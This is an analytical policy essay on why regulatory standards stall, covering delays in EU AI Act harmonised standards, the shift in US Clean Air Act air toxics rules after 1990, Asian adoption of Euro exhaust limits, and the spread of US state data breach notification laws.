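If company B in the earlier example saves 3 for every year that the safety rule isn't in force, it needs 5 from A to agree today instead of 2, but A can offer at most 4. The talks fail even if concessions keep their full value, so a committee can stall without the loss of value that Simcoe's result requires. Together the companies would get 27 by waiting and 26 by agreeing, so waiting makes sense for them. These totals leave out the harm that waiting does to the people the rule was supposed to protect.

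Whether a company saves money when a standard is late depends on whether legislators postpone the law as well. Suppose compliance costs a company 3 units a year with a standard and 5 without one, because it then has to develop and defend its own method. If the law takes effect on a fixed date, each year without a standard costs the company an extra 2 units, so it should want the committee to hurry. If legislators postpone the law whenever the standard is late, each year without a standard saves the company 3 units, so it benefits from delay.

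The EU moved from the first case towards the second in July 2026. Companies may have expected this, because claims that the Commission was considering a delay were already circulating in 2025, according to the blogger Adam Leon Smith. There is no public evidence that any member of JTC 21 held up a draft for this reason, and many members would lose from a delay. Companies that have already spent money on compliance don't want their rivals excused, and others want certainty about the rules more than extra time.

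A member that dislikes a strict standard may also find it easier to make the standard vague than to delay it. For example, if members of a safety committee want different pass marks for software that sorts CVs, they can agree that the provider shall set a suitable target itself. The committee finishes on time, but the standard has no pass mark, so a study that counts only days of delay would miss some of what goes wrong in safety standards. Internet committees have less room for vagueness, because two products that follow a vague protocol won't connect.

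### How Europe's AI standards fell behind

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, with a deadline of April 2025. After the committee missed it, the Commission updated the request in June 2025 to match the final Act and moved the deadline to August, which the committee also missed.

In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The regular working groups would receive these drafts for information and final comments. Each draft would then go to public enquiry, where national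 standards bodies and other interested parties can comment. If the result was positive, the draft could skip the usual formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version of the standard.

Shortcuts like these have drawbacks. Working-group members who had argued over a text for years would see it again only when it was nearly finished. If a consumer group finds a serious gap during the enquiry but the result is positive overall, the standard can still be published with the gap in it. If the Commission then cites the standard, companies that follow it gain the presumption of conformity until a revised version replaces it. The small group also isn't a neutral party of the kind Farrell and Simcoe describe, because its members come from the committee and may favour their own solutions.

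CEN and CENELEC say they consulted the organisations that represent groups such as consumers and small companies in European standardisation, that the enquiry stays open to everyone, and that the measures are temporary. Their defence is partly convincing, since a late standard harms consumers too.

The EU then changed the law through the Digital Omnibus, which Parliament approved on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. The Council of national ministers approved it on 29 June, and both institutions signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the *Official Journal of the European Union* on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

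| | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | End of 2026 (the standards bodies' target) |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The deadline moved back sixteen months for the listed uses and twelve months for the regulated products. The law's recitals give reasons including the late standards and member states' slowness in appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. According to the recitals, the Commission should only make sure that the supporting documents arrive in time.

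Going into December 2026, the AI Act has one harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management. In a timeline updated on 21 October, the European Parliament's research service described all the others, including those on accuracy and robustness, as still under development. The Commission hasn't yet asked for standards for general-purpose models and points companies to its code of practice instead.

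The last stages of EN 18286, from public enquiry to citation in the Official Journal, took 349 days, and formal approval closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry. At that speed, a draft on robustness would have to enter public enquiry by 18 December 2026 to be cited by 2 December 2027, and companies would then have no time to apply it before the duties began. Skipping the formal vote could save some time, but the Commission would still have to review the text.

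### Was the timetable realistic?

The simplest of several explanations observers give for the delay is that the committee had too much to do in too little time. The Commission's original request gave the new committee, JTC 21, 23 months to write standards in ten areas. In Simcoe's data, experienced engineers at the IETF took an average of 25 months from the first draft to finish a single internet standard. The comparison is inexact because the IETF figure counts only the time after somebody submits a draft, while JTC 21 had been at work since 2021, but JTC 21 also had a whole set of standards to write.

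The committee's instructions also changed during the work, and the updated request arrived only about two months before the new deadline. The final Act had been public since July 2024, so the update can't have been a complete surprise, but drafts written to fit the proposal still needed checking against the final text.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products, dates from October 2024. Its first standard came out almost 25 months later, on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. EN 18286 also came about 25 months after the AI Act. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that the European system needs roughly this long to produce even the first standard for a new law.

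The Digital Omnibus directs the Commission to request further standards for companies that must follow both the AI Act and older product laws. These are supposed to build on the AI standards that JTC 21 has yet to finish.

### Is AI too hard to measure?

Smith also argues that the Commission asked for standards on matters where no state of the art exists. This is true of robustness, as earlier sections showed. Committees can't agree on tests that researchers haven't invented, which probably explains why the standards on accuracy and robustness are among the missing ones.

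Difficulty of measurement can't explain why the quality-management standard, EN 18286, was late. It sets out procedures that a company should have and needs no new science, yet JTC 21 finished it more than fourteen months after the original deadline. The drafts on accuracy and robustness are about nineteen months late so far. If EN 18286 shows how late JTC 21 would have been without a measurement problem, most of that delay has other causes. The comparison is rough, because the committee may have given EN 18286 priority and because the other standards may still take years.

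Older industries can also wait years for standards, even when they have good measurements. Smith mentions a European cement standard, EN 197-1, that has been under revision for more than a decade, although engineers have long known how to test cement. Until 2025, manufacturers of wireless devices also had no harmonised standards for some of their cybersecurity duties, and nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive outside assessment.

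### Are companies holding up the work?

Simcoe's evidence best supports conflict of interest as a general explanation, but nobody has tested it on JTC 21. He could measure commercial influence at the IETF because its mailing lists are public and participants' email addresses show where they work. JTC 21 doesn't publish a comparable record.

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the European Commission for documents showing which organisations the committee's experts worked for, along with the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission answered in August that it held no documents with the experts' affiliations and didn't receive the agendas and minutes directly. The group took its case to the European Ombudsman, arguing that harmonised standards have been part of EU law since the EU's Court of Justice ruled on *James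 Elliott Construction* in 2016, so the people who write them should be as open as other lawmakers. It also complained that a few large companies dominate the work, and it wants consultants to name the clients they represent.

The Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity, run by the standards bodies and based on consensus. It pointed to its own monitoring and to the reports that CEN and CENELEC must send it every six months, which must cover how well small companies and civil society are represented. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, partly agreed with the group. She asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

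Knowing who employs the experts wouldn't speed up the committee, but it would let researchers repeat Simcoe's comparison, for example by checking whether drafts with more company experts took longer than others in the same committee. This check has become more important since October 2025, because the six late drafts now depend on a small group.

The legal force of these standards gives companies a strong reason to fight over them. A company whose existing practice becomes the harmonised standard gets the presumption of conformity with little change to its products, while its rivals have to change theirs. In Simcoe's terms, this makes ω large. Concessions are also likely to be costly, because companies can trade patent licences, but a civil-society group that wants stricter protection against discrimination has little use for one. Both conditions for excessive delay therefore seem to hold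 for JTC 21, though this is inferred from the model, not observed in the committee.

### Is the committee too broad?

CEN and CENELEC say JTC 21 has drawn the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation. Smith calls it one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and says the need to build consensus among so many people is one cause of the delay.

In Simcoe's model, adding members to a committee can lengthen or shorten the delay. More members have to agree, but each has a smaller chance of winning and so less reason to hold out for its own design. In a very large committee, the model's excess delay disappears. But real committees of this size usually split into a few camps, and two camps of fifty members can hold out against each other as stubbornly as two companies.

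A broad committee also has benefits that a measure of its speed leaves out. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the European consumer body ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning and pushed for clearer requirements. Companies might have finished sooner without ANEC, but they would have had less reason to write requirements that an outsider could check. Such requirements matter more for a safety standard than for an internet protocol, which an engineer can test by connecting two computers.

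The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the trouble lies in the AI Act itself, which she says demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Digital Omnibus only postponed the problem. If she's right, a faster committee would just run into the unworkable requirements sooner. The delay in standards doesn't show whether she is right, because a committee that can't write a test for robustness may be facing an excessive demand, or a reasonable one made before the science was ready. Legislators can fix an excessive demand by changing the law, but only researchers can supply a missing test.

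## Why did US air pollution law stall on safe limits and then speed up?

In 1970 the US Congress told the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit hazardous air pollutants to a level that protected public health with "an ample margin of safety". For many of these pollutants, nobody knew a safe level. Like the committee now working on AI robustness, the agency had to supply a number before scientists could determine one. By 1990 it had listed eight pollutants as hazardous and set limits for seven.

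Congress then rewrote the provision, section 112 of the Clean Air Act, so that EPA could start from what the cleanest factories already achieved. By about 2004 the agency had set limits for the large industries on its list. The same agency dealt with much the same pollutants under both versions of the law, so the change is close to an experiment in how the wording of a regulator's duty affects what it produces.

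### What the 1970 law demanded

Under the 1970 law, EPA first decided whether a pollutant was hazardous, meaning roughly that it could increase deaths or serious illness. Once EPA listed a pollutant, it had 180 days to propose limits for the plants that emitted it and another 180 days to make them final. Existing plants then had 90 days to comply, though EPA could give a plant up to two more years. Anyone could sue the agency for missing a deadline.

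According to Graham's *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* (1985), the Senate's draft was stricter. It would have banned all emissions of a hazardous pollutant unless EPA could show that an exception would do no harm. The Senate committee expected the section to cover only a few substances, such as asbestos and mercury. The final text replaced the ban with the "ample margin of safety" and didn't say whether EPA could consider cost. By 1977, EPA had listed 37 priority candidates, many of them suspected causes of cancer, so the procedure had to handle far more substances than the committee had expected.

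The agency listed asbestos, beryllium and mercury in 1971. By 1984 it had added vinyl chloride, benzene, arsenic, radioactive substances and coke oven emissions. By 1990 it had set limits for all of these except coke oven emissions. According to *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions* (Garrett and Winner, 1992), the limits covered only some of the sources of each pollutant.

### Why EPA listed so few pollutants

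Graham blames the design of the law more than the people running the agency, because the law worked badly under each of EPA's first five administrators, who came from different parties and differed in their commitment to the environment. Politics still mattered, and he calls the record under Anne Gorsuch, who ran EPA from 1981 to 1983, "abysmal" because the agency listed no pollutants and set no limits under section 112 in that time.

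Carcinogens posed the hardest problem. EPA assumed that any dose of a carcinogen adds some risk, so only zero emissions would be completely safe. In 1975 the agency considered requiring zero emissions of vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, but concluded that this could close an entire industry. Its 1976 rule instead required plants to use the best available control technology, which EPA expected to cut emissions by 95%. EPA estimated that up to twenty people a year were getting cancer from living near uncontrolled plants, and that the rule would reduce that to about one. The agency didn't say whether one case a year amounted to an ample margin of safety.

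Environmental groups challenged the rule, and the dispute lasted eleven years. In *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected both sides' readings of the law. EPA didn't have to ban emissions, but it couldn't simply adopt whatever the best technology achieved. It first had to decide what level was safe by looking only at health, and could then consider cost and feasibility when it chose the extra margin of safety. The court didn't say how much risk counted as safe, so EPA still had to make the choice it had avoided since 1970. In a 1989 rule on benzene, the agency said it would normally accept a lifetime cancer risk of up to 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, usually modeled as being next to the plant day and night for 70 years.

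EPA also wanted strong proof before it listed a pollutant, because listing one meant it had to set strict limits. The law didn't specify what evidence was enough, so the agency wrote a health assessment for each candidate and sent it to a panel of outside scientists. The assessment took one to two years, and the review took another three to six months. By June 1983 EPA had started assessments for 19 of the 37 priority pollutants, and the panel had approved two. Much of the argument was about how to estimate the risk to a plant's neighbours from studies of animals or workers exposed to far higher doses.

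Listing was close to irreversible, since EPA could remove a pollutant only by finding that it "clearly" wasn't hazardous. The law gave EPA one year after listing to propose and finish limits, but Graham estimates that the agency needed at least two years to propose them and another year to finish them. Listing a pollutant therefore almost guaranteed that EPA would break the law and could be sued, so it put off listing. By 1985, EPA was publishing notices that it *intended* to list a chemical, according to *Status of EPA's Efforts To Regulate Chemical Substances as Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1985), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. These notices had no legal force and didn't trigger the deadlines.

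Lawsuits sped up some rules and slowed others. EPA finished its limits for asbestos, beryllium and mercury only after an environmental group obtained a court order. But later orders on benzene, arsenic and radioactive substances took staff away from other pollutants. The order on radioactive substances forced EPA to propose limits before it had estimated the risk, and the agency later withdrew them because the risk looked insignificant. The likelihood of lawsuits from industry also pushed EPA towards longer and more elaborate studies, according to *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992).

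### What Congress changed in 1990

In the 1990 amendments, Congress wrote 189 pollutants into the statute, so EPA no longer had to prove that each one was hazardous before it could act. The agency could still add or remove substances, and has since removed four and added one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026).

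EPA then had to list the industries that emitted these pollutants. Its first list, from July 1992, had 174 categories. The rules would apply to one industry at a time, such as oil refineries or steel mills, instead of one pollutant at a time. The strictest requirements covered "major sources", plants that could emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined.

Congress also required EPA to issue limits for 40 categories within two years, a quarter of all categories within four, half within seven, and the rest by 15 November 2000. If the agency was more than eighteen months late for a category, every major plant in it would have to apply to its state for an individual limit. Lawyers called this the "hammer" because it threatened companies and states with a lot of work.

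The most important change was that EPA had to require the greatest reduction in pollution it judged achievable, taking cost into account, instead of working out how much pollution was safe. A limit like this, based on what the best existing practice achieves, is called a technology-based limit. Congress also set a minimum strictness, known as the floor, that EPA couldn't relax on grounds of cost.

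### How the floor works

For existing plants, the floor is the average performance of the cleanest 12% of plants in the category, or of the cleanest five if the category has fewer than 30. A new plant has to match the best-controlled similar plant.

Suppose 50 plants make the same product, and the cleanest 12%, or six plants, emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 grams of a pollutant per tonne of product, while the other 44 emit between 8 and 60. The six average 4 grams, so EPA can't set a weaker limit than that for any existing plant. At 4 grams, four plants already comply and the other 46, including two of the cleanest six, have to cut their emissions. A new plant may emit no more than 2 grams. If the category had only 20 plants with the same leaders, the floor for existing plants would be the average of the best five, or 3.4 grams.

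EPA can also set a stricter limit. If a filter would bring every plant down to 1 gram at a reasonable cost, EPA can require 1 gram. The EPA's *Setting Emissions Standards for Major Sources of Toxic Air Pollutants* explains that plants can meet a numerical limit however they like, so they don't have to buy any particular equipment.

To calculate the floor, EPA needs to know what the plants emit, but not how many people will get cancer at 4 grams. Companies can still dispute the data or argue that their plant belongs in another category, but measurements and records can settle most of these disputes, whereas they could not settle whether a cancer risk was small enough.

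The agency still had to measure emissions, just as a similar limit on AI systems would need an agreed metric. In 1991 EPA had no measurement method for 149 of the 189 pollutants and had been validating about three new methods a year, according to testimony by an official of Congress's auditors (Peach, 1991, *EPA's Strategy and Resources May Be Inadequate to Control Air Toxics*). At that pace it would have needed fifty years to cover the rest. EPA worked around this by measuring something easier, such as all the volatile organic compounds leaving a plant, and estimating the listed pollutants from that. Its own researchers warned that such a group mixes substances of very different toxicity.

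Some emissions, such as asbestos dust from a demolition site, are hard to measure. Parts of EPA's original asbestos rule told companies how to do the work, and in 1978 the Supreme Court struck those parts down because it read the law as requiring numerical limits. Congress then let the agency prescribe working methods where it couldn't set a limit, and the 1990 law kept that option.

### What EPA produced

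By July 2002 EPA had issued final limits for 87 categories of industry and had dropped or merged 63 others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Toxics* (2002). The last deadline had passed twenty months earlier, but 46 categories still had no limits. A White House review in 2004 counted 96 technology-based standards, some covering several categories. EPA finished the standards for large sources about four years late, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. EPA's *Reducing Emissions of Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2025) puts the total at more than 174 categories of major industrial sources and projects that the limits will cut emissions by about 1.7 million tons a year once they are fully in force.

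Comparing seven limits with 174 exaggerates the difference, because the first figure counts pollutants and the second counts industries. Measured emissions are a better guide, and EPA's *Cleaner Power Plants* has figures for mercury, in tons per year:

| Source of mercury | 1990 | 2005 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal waste incinerators | 57 | 2 | 96% |
| Medical waste incinerators | 51 | 1 | 98% |
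| Power plants | 59 | 53 | 10% |

Incinerators got mercury limits in the 1990s, under a companion section of the 1990 law that uses the same kind of floor. Power plants had none in this period because Congress had told EPA to study them first. The limits don't fully explain the difference in emissions, since battery makers had also cut most of their mercury use, which left less of it in the rubbish. Many hospitals closed their incinerators, which reduced emissions but may have moved the waste elsewhere.

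### The health question comes back

Congress kept safe limits as a goal. Within eight years of setting a technology-based limit, EPA must check how much risk remains and tighten the limit if it doesn't protect health with an ample margin of safety. The agency roughly follows its 1989 benzene rule. It must act on lifetime cancer risks above 100 in a million, can leave those below 1 in a million alone, and can weigh cost and feasibility for those in between. It reviews health risk once for each standard, but must check every eight years whether better control methods have appeared.

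These reviews fell further behind schedule than the limits did. The coke oven review was due in 2001, and EPA finished it in April 2005. EPA's *Risk and Technology Review of the National Emissions Standards* (2026) lists 23 final reviews from 2020 alone. Most of these reviews were due by 2012, since the agency had finished most of the underlying standards by 2004.

The delay did less harm than the one before 1990, because plants already had to meet a limit while EPA studied the remaining risk. Under the 1970 law, they could emit a pollutant freely until the agency finished its studies. But EPA scientists estimated in 1991 that 25% to 40% of sources would still pose significant health risks after installing the required controls.

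### Objections to limits based on current practice

Critics worried that the floor would lock in whatever an industry was already doing. In May 1991 EPA proposed dividing the major sources into 760 subcategories, three times as many as the Senate had expected. State pollution officials and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that in a very narrow group even the best plants would be much like the worst. In the invented example, if EPA put the 25 oldest plants in their own group, and the best five averaged 12 grams, the floor for those plants would be 12 instead of 4. EPA's 1992 list of 174 categories was much shorter, but companies still have a reason to argue that their plants are a special case.

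The floor also requires little where no plant controls its emissions. If all 50 plants emit about 50 grams, so do the best six. For some pollutants EPA set no limit at all, arguing that no plant had suitable equipment. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this in 2000, because some plants emit less than others even without special equipment, for example by using cleaner raw materials. In 2007 the court struck down the limits for brick and ceramics kilns, partly for similar reasons. These rulings made the law stricter, but other plants may have no practical way to meet a limit based on naturally clean clay.

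The floor is only a minimum. EPA must consider going beyond it, new plants must match the best-performing ones, and the eight-year reviews can raise the standard as technology improves. But all of these depend on the agency choosing to act, which the floor was supposed to make less necessary.

EPA also missed most of its deadlines. Auditors counted 453 requirements in the air toxics programme, according to Government Executive's *EPA implementation of air toxics program inadequate* (2006). Of the 303 already due, EPA had met 12 on time and 202 late, and hadn't met the other 89. Many of the missing rules were for small sources of pollution. In 2006 a federal judge called the agency's work on air toxics "grossly delinquent" and rejected its argument that it lacked resources, according to the environmental law group Earthjustice (*Federal Court Holds Environmental Protection Agency's Air Toxics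 Efforts "Grossly Delinquent"*).

The hammer also did not work as Congress had intended. When the date arrived in May 2002, EPA still had not set limits for 56 categories with an estimated 84,000 plants. It gave the plants two more years to submit the detailed part of their applications, and the Sierra Club, another environmental group, sued. Businesses estimated that each application would cost $10,000 to $50,000, so enforcing the hammer could have cost $840 million to $4.2 billion, which gave the agency good reason not to do it.

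Technology-based limits are also reversible. In 2024 EPA tightened its limits for coal-fired power plants, and in February 2026 it repealed the change.

In 1992 Wichers and colleagues predicted that the new programme might be no more effective than the old one. They were wrong about how many limits EPA would set, but the agency was still late in setting them and kept losing lawsuits.

### Which change made the difference?

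Congress changed the basis of the limits, the list of pollutants and the deadlines at the same time, and public support for regulation had also grown. In 1989 the government published its first national inventory of toxic releases, and according to EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*, industry was reporting more than 2.7 billion pounds of toxic air emissions a year. Garrett and Winner think many observers had previously seen air toxics mainly as a workplace problem. No second agency was working under the old law after 1990 for comparison, so nobody can measure how much each change contributed.

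In 1977 Congress named four pollutants or groups of pollutants, including arsenic and cadmium, and gave EPA one or two years to decide whether each was hazardous. It still required EPA to base limits on health. EPA listed arsenic and radioactive substances but had set final limits for neither by 1985, and it never listed the other two. Naming pollutants and setting deadlines therefore achieved little without a change in how EPA set limits, although the 1977 law also had no automatic consequence for missing a deadline.

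The vinyl chloride rule also suggests that technology-based limits are faster to set. EPA based it on the best available technology and finished it ten months after listing the gas, while benzene took seven years from listing to its first final limits. Part of the gap arose because EPA delayed listing vinyl chloride until its proposal was ready. After 1990, EPA issued technology-based limits faster than it completed health reviews, under the same law and often with the same staff. But the health reviews also lacked a hammer, a fallback requirement that took effect if EPA missed its deadline.

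GAO's *Clean Air Act* found in 2005 that, even with deadlines, EPA had been late on 256 of 338 dated requirements across three parts of the 1990 law. But the deadlines gave environmental groups a fixed date to sue over, which the old law lacked for any pollutant that EPA hadn't listed. The change to technology-based limits probably mattered most, because it removed the question that had held up the agency for two decades. The list and the deadlines then made it harder for EPA to avoid using its new method.

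### How Europe's exhaust limits reached Asia

Limits based on existing technology can also spread to other countries. Car exhaust limits converged among the industrialised countries largely because EU law bound most of them. Many Asian governments copied the European limits without being required to.

The EU tightened its limits in stages, from Euro 1 in 1992 to Euro 6 in 2014. Each stage limits the grams of each pollutant a car may emit per kilometre and specifies the test. The car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments analyse its exhaust. India applied a version of Euro 1 to new cars in April 2000, with the same limit of 2.72 grams of carbon monoxide per kilometre for small cars. In April 2020 it went straight from its fourth stage to its sixth, which closely follows Euro 6. Its lag behind the EU fell from more than seven years to less than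 six. China began using European limits at about the same time as India, and Thailand, Indonesia, Vietnam and the Philippines have also adopted European stages.

These governments could copy a complete technical requirement that specified what to measure, how to test it and what counted as a pass. They didn't have to decide how much exhaust was safe, because each European limit reflected what carmakers could achieve with equipment such as catalytic converters. Manufacturers that sold in Europe already made cars that passed, and local ones could buy the parts. A government could also start with an old, lenient stage of the European limits and announce the next one years ahead, so that companies had time to prepare.

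The main obstacle was often fuel. Lead ruins catalytic converters and sulphur makes them less effective, so a strict limit does little until refineries produce cleaner petrol and diesel. India introduced several stages of its limits first in Delhi and other large cities, where cleaner fuel was available, and its refiners had to cut sulphur to 10 parts per million for the sixth stage.

Not every Asian government chose the European series. Japan developed its own limits, South Korea followed American limits for petrol cars and European ones for diesels, and China's sixth stage combines European and American elements. All three countries had an established industry and testing laboratories, which made it easier to depart from the European template.

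Countries that copied the European test also copied its faults. Many diesel cars passed in the laboratory but emitted several times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, because manufacturers had tuned them to the test and, in some cases, cheated with software that detected it. The EU added a road test in 2017, and India followed in 2023.

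## Why did breach notification laws spread while "reasonable security" stayed undefined?

Every US state requires companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen. *Comparative Analysis of Data Breach Laws* (Hayes, 2020) reviewed the laws of all fifty states and the District of Columbia as of the end of 2018 and found that only sixteen also required reasonable security measures to prevent the theft. Few of those sixteen gave any detail about what counted as reasonable. Both duties apply to the same companies and the same data, so comparing them is cleaner than comparing rules on car exhaust with rules on soil.

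### How one state's law reached fifty

In April 2002 hackers broke into a California state data centre that held payroll records for about 265,000 state employees, including the legislators. The state took weeks to tell them. That September California enacted the first general breach notification law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002). The final votes were 78 to 0 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate, according to Plural's *SB 1386* (2002). Joe Simitian, who co-introduced the law, later attributed much of its passage to chance, including a spelling error and a newspaper story.

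California's breach notification law took effect on 1 July 2003, and for more than a year no other state followed. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. At first it notified only Californians, because only California required it to. Politicians in other states demanded notice for their residents too, and the company eventually notified about 163,000 people.

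*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) counts eight laws that took effect in 2005, nineteen in 2006, eight in 2007, six in 2008 and three in 2009. Including California's, that made 45. The spread from five states to 45 took about four years, as the diffusion model predicts for an average policy in Boushey's sample. The last two states, South Dakota and Alabama, enacted their laws in March 2018.

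The ChoicePoint case made the effect of California's law easy to observe, since anyone could see who had and hadn't received a letter. The law also cost companies little until they had a breach, and legislators could vote for it without knowing what good security looks like. The duty to notify depends on where the victim lives, so a retailer in Oregon with Californian customers already had to comply. Once a company had a procedure for writing to Californians, writing to Texans as well cost it little more, which probably weakened the opposition in other states.

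### What the states copied and what they changed

According to *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting* (Bingisser, 2008), most states followed California's model. The table compares California's original text with Hayes's counts for all 51 laws, including California's.

| | California, 2002 | All 51 laws, end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a breach | Unauthorised acquisition that compromises the data's "security, confidentiality, or integrity" | 50 cover unauthorised acquisition; 28 use California's phrase |
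| Personal information | Name plus social security number, driver's licence number, or account number with its access code | The same core almost everywhere; a minority add biometric data |
| Trigger | Somebody acquired the data, or probably did | Most also require a risk of harm, fraud or misuse |
| Deadline | "Without unreasonable delay" | 34 similarly vague; 16 set a limit of 30 to 90 days |
| Encryption | No notice if the data were encrypted | Similar exemption almost everywhere; 27 require notice if the thief also got the key |
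| Notice by email, website and media instead of by letter | If letters would cost over $250,000 or go to more than 500,000 people | Thresholds from $5,000 to $500,000 and from 1,000 to 500,000 people |

The last row most closely matches the environmental data. Other states copied the idea of allowing a cheaper form of notice above a threshold, but their cost thresholds differ by a factor of up to 100 and their headcount thresholds by a factor of up to 500. They had no technical reason to choose different numbers, since posting a letter costs about the same in any state, and they could have copied the numbers along with the rest of the text.

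The trigger for notice matters more to victims. Under California's text, a company had to write to people once somebody had probably acquired their data. In most other states, the company first decides whether harm is likely. Alabama's threshold is "substantial" harm, and South Carolina's is a "material" risk. A company that decides the threshold isn't met sends no letters, and by Hayes's count only eleven states make it keep a record of that decision. As with New York City's hiring law, an outsider who sees no notice can't tell why.

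California's encryption exemption was a kind of safe harbour, but the 2002 law did not define encryption. A company that used an easily broken method could argue that it was exempt. Twenty-seven states have closed the most obvious gap by requiring notice when the thief also has the key.

Deadlines have slowly become more precise. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) counts 20 laws with a numerical deadline in force on 1 January 2026, compared with 16 in Hayes's study. The two studies classify a few states differently, so the rise is approximate, but Indiana, Texas, New York and California have all replaced vague wording with a number. Connecticut cut its limit from 90 days to 60 and Washington from 45 to 30. California, which had supplied the vague wording, adopted a 30-day limit in October 2025, 23 years after its original law (LegiScan, *CA SB446*, 2025).

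States that passed breach notification laws late were more likely to include a numerical deadline from the start. Of the five states without a law at the end of 2009, three (Alabama, New Mexico and South Dakota) had a numerical deadline by the end of 2018, compared with 13 of the other 46 jurisdictions. Five is a small group, but Alabama, the last state to pass a law, apparently took provisions from many earlier ones, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *Alabama Becomes the Final State to Enact a Data Breach Notification Law* (2018).

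Privacy Rights Clearinghouse checked California breach notices from 2020 to 2025 for which it knew the dates of both the breach and the letter, and found that only about 10% would have met a 30-day deadline. This is a little unfair to the companies, because it counts from the breach, which a company may not discover for months.

### Did the laws reduce identity theft?

Romanosky and colleagues estimated that adopting a breach law reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. They used half-yearly counts, by state, of complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in complaints between states that had just adopted a law and states that hadn't yet. They controlled for income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud.

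The researchers couldn't just count breaches, because the laws make companies report breaches they would once have kept quiet, so the number goes up whether or not security improves. Complaints have a similar weakness, since a person who receives a notification letter may be more likely to complain. They tried to correct for this by counting newspaper stories about identity theft in each state.

The estimate is not very stable. A 2008 draft found no statistically significant effect, according to *Please read more carefully* on Adam Shostack's blog. A later version put the reduction at 5.7%, or about 4% when measured by complaints per head. That version also found no sign that stricter laws worked better than lenient ones.

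Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, estimated the effect of each provision separately by comparing each state that adopted it with a weighted mix of states that had not. The basic duty to notify consumers reduced identity-theft reports by about 3% to 5%. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator as well reduced them by about 10%, as did extending the duty to encrypted data. Laws that required notice even when the company judged the risk to be low were associated with an increase of about 5%. Identity theft itself may have risen, for example because people stopped reading the letters, or the letters may have prompted more complaints.

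*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, or in later misuse of the stolen data. Its breach counts have the reporting problem that Romanosky and colleagues avoided, but its result on misuse is harder to dismiss. The laws probably reduced identity theft by a few per cent at most.

One reason may be that neither consumers nor companies respond much. Fewer than 10% of the people ChoicePoint notified took up its offer of free credit monitoring. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) found no sign of the customer losses that companies are supposed to fear after Home Depot disclosed in 2014 that thieves had taken 56 million card numbers. The paper compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a branch of its main rival, Lowe's, within three miles with 114 that didn't,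 on the theory that only customers near a Lowe's could easily leave. Sales and customer visits at the two groups didn't diverge over the following weeks. The sales figures are too noisy to rule out a moderate loss, though the visit figures rule out a relative fall of much more than 5%. The comparison would also miss a loss that hit all the stores equally.

At least 45 states already had a breach notification law by 2011, when the first estimate showing a benefit from these laws appeared in a journal. The states copied a law whose purpose was popular and whose wording was available, since they had no proven results to learn from.

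### What counts as reasonable security?

A notification law requires a company to act after a known event. A security duty applies all the time and covers everything from door locks to software updates, so a legislature writing it precisely would have to settle hundreds of questions for businesses as different as a bank and a dentist. Under Kaplow's cost argument, precise rules are better when a duty applies millions of times, as this one does, but the right requirements change so often and vary so much between businesses that the advantage mostly disappears.

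Some states tried to define "reasonable security". According to Hayes, Massachusetts and Oregon have the most detailed requirements. Massachusetts requires secure logins, encryption, firewalls, current antivirus software and staff training, but its rule that firewall protection be "reasonably up-to-date" is still vague.

At the federal level, the FTC has done the most to define "reasonable security." Section 5 of the FTC Act of 1914 prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices and doesn't mention computers. Since the early 2000s, the agency has used it against companies with poor data security, nearly all of which settled. Each settlement came with a public complaint that listed what the company had done wrong, such as storing card numbers unencrypted. Lawyers read these complaints to learn what the agency considered unreasonable, though no court had ruled on most of them.

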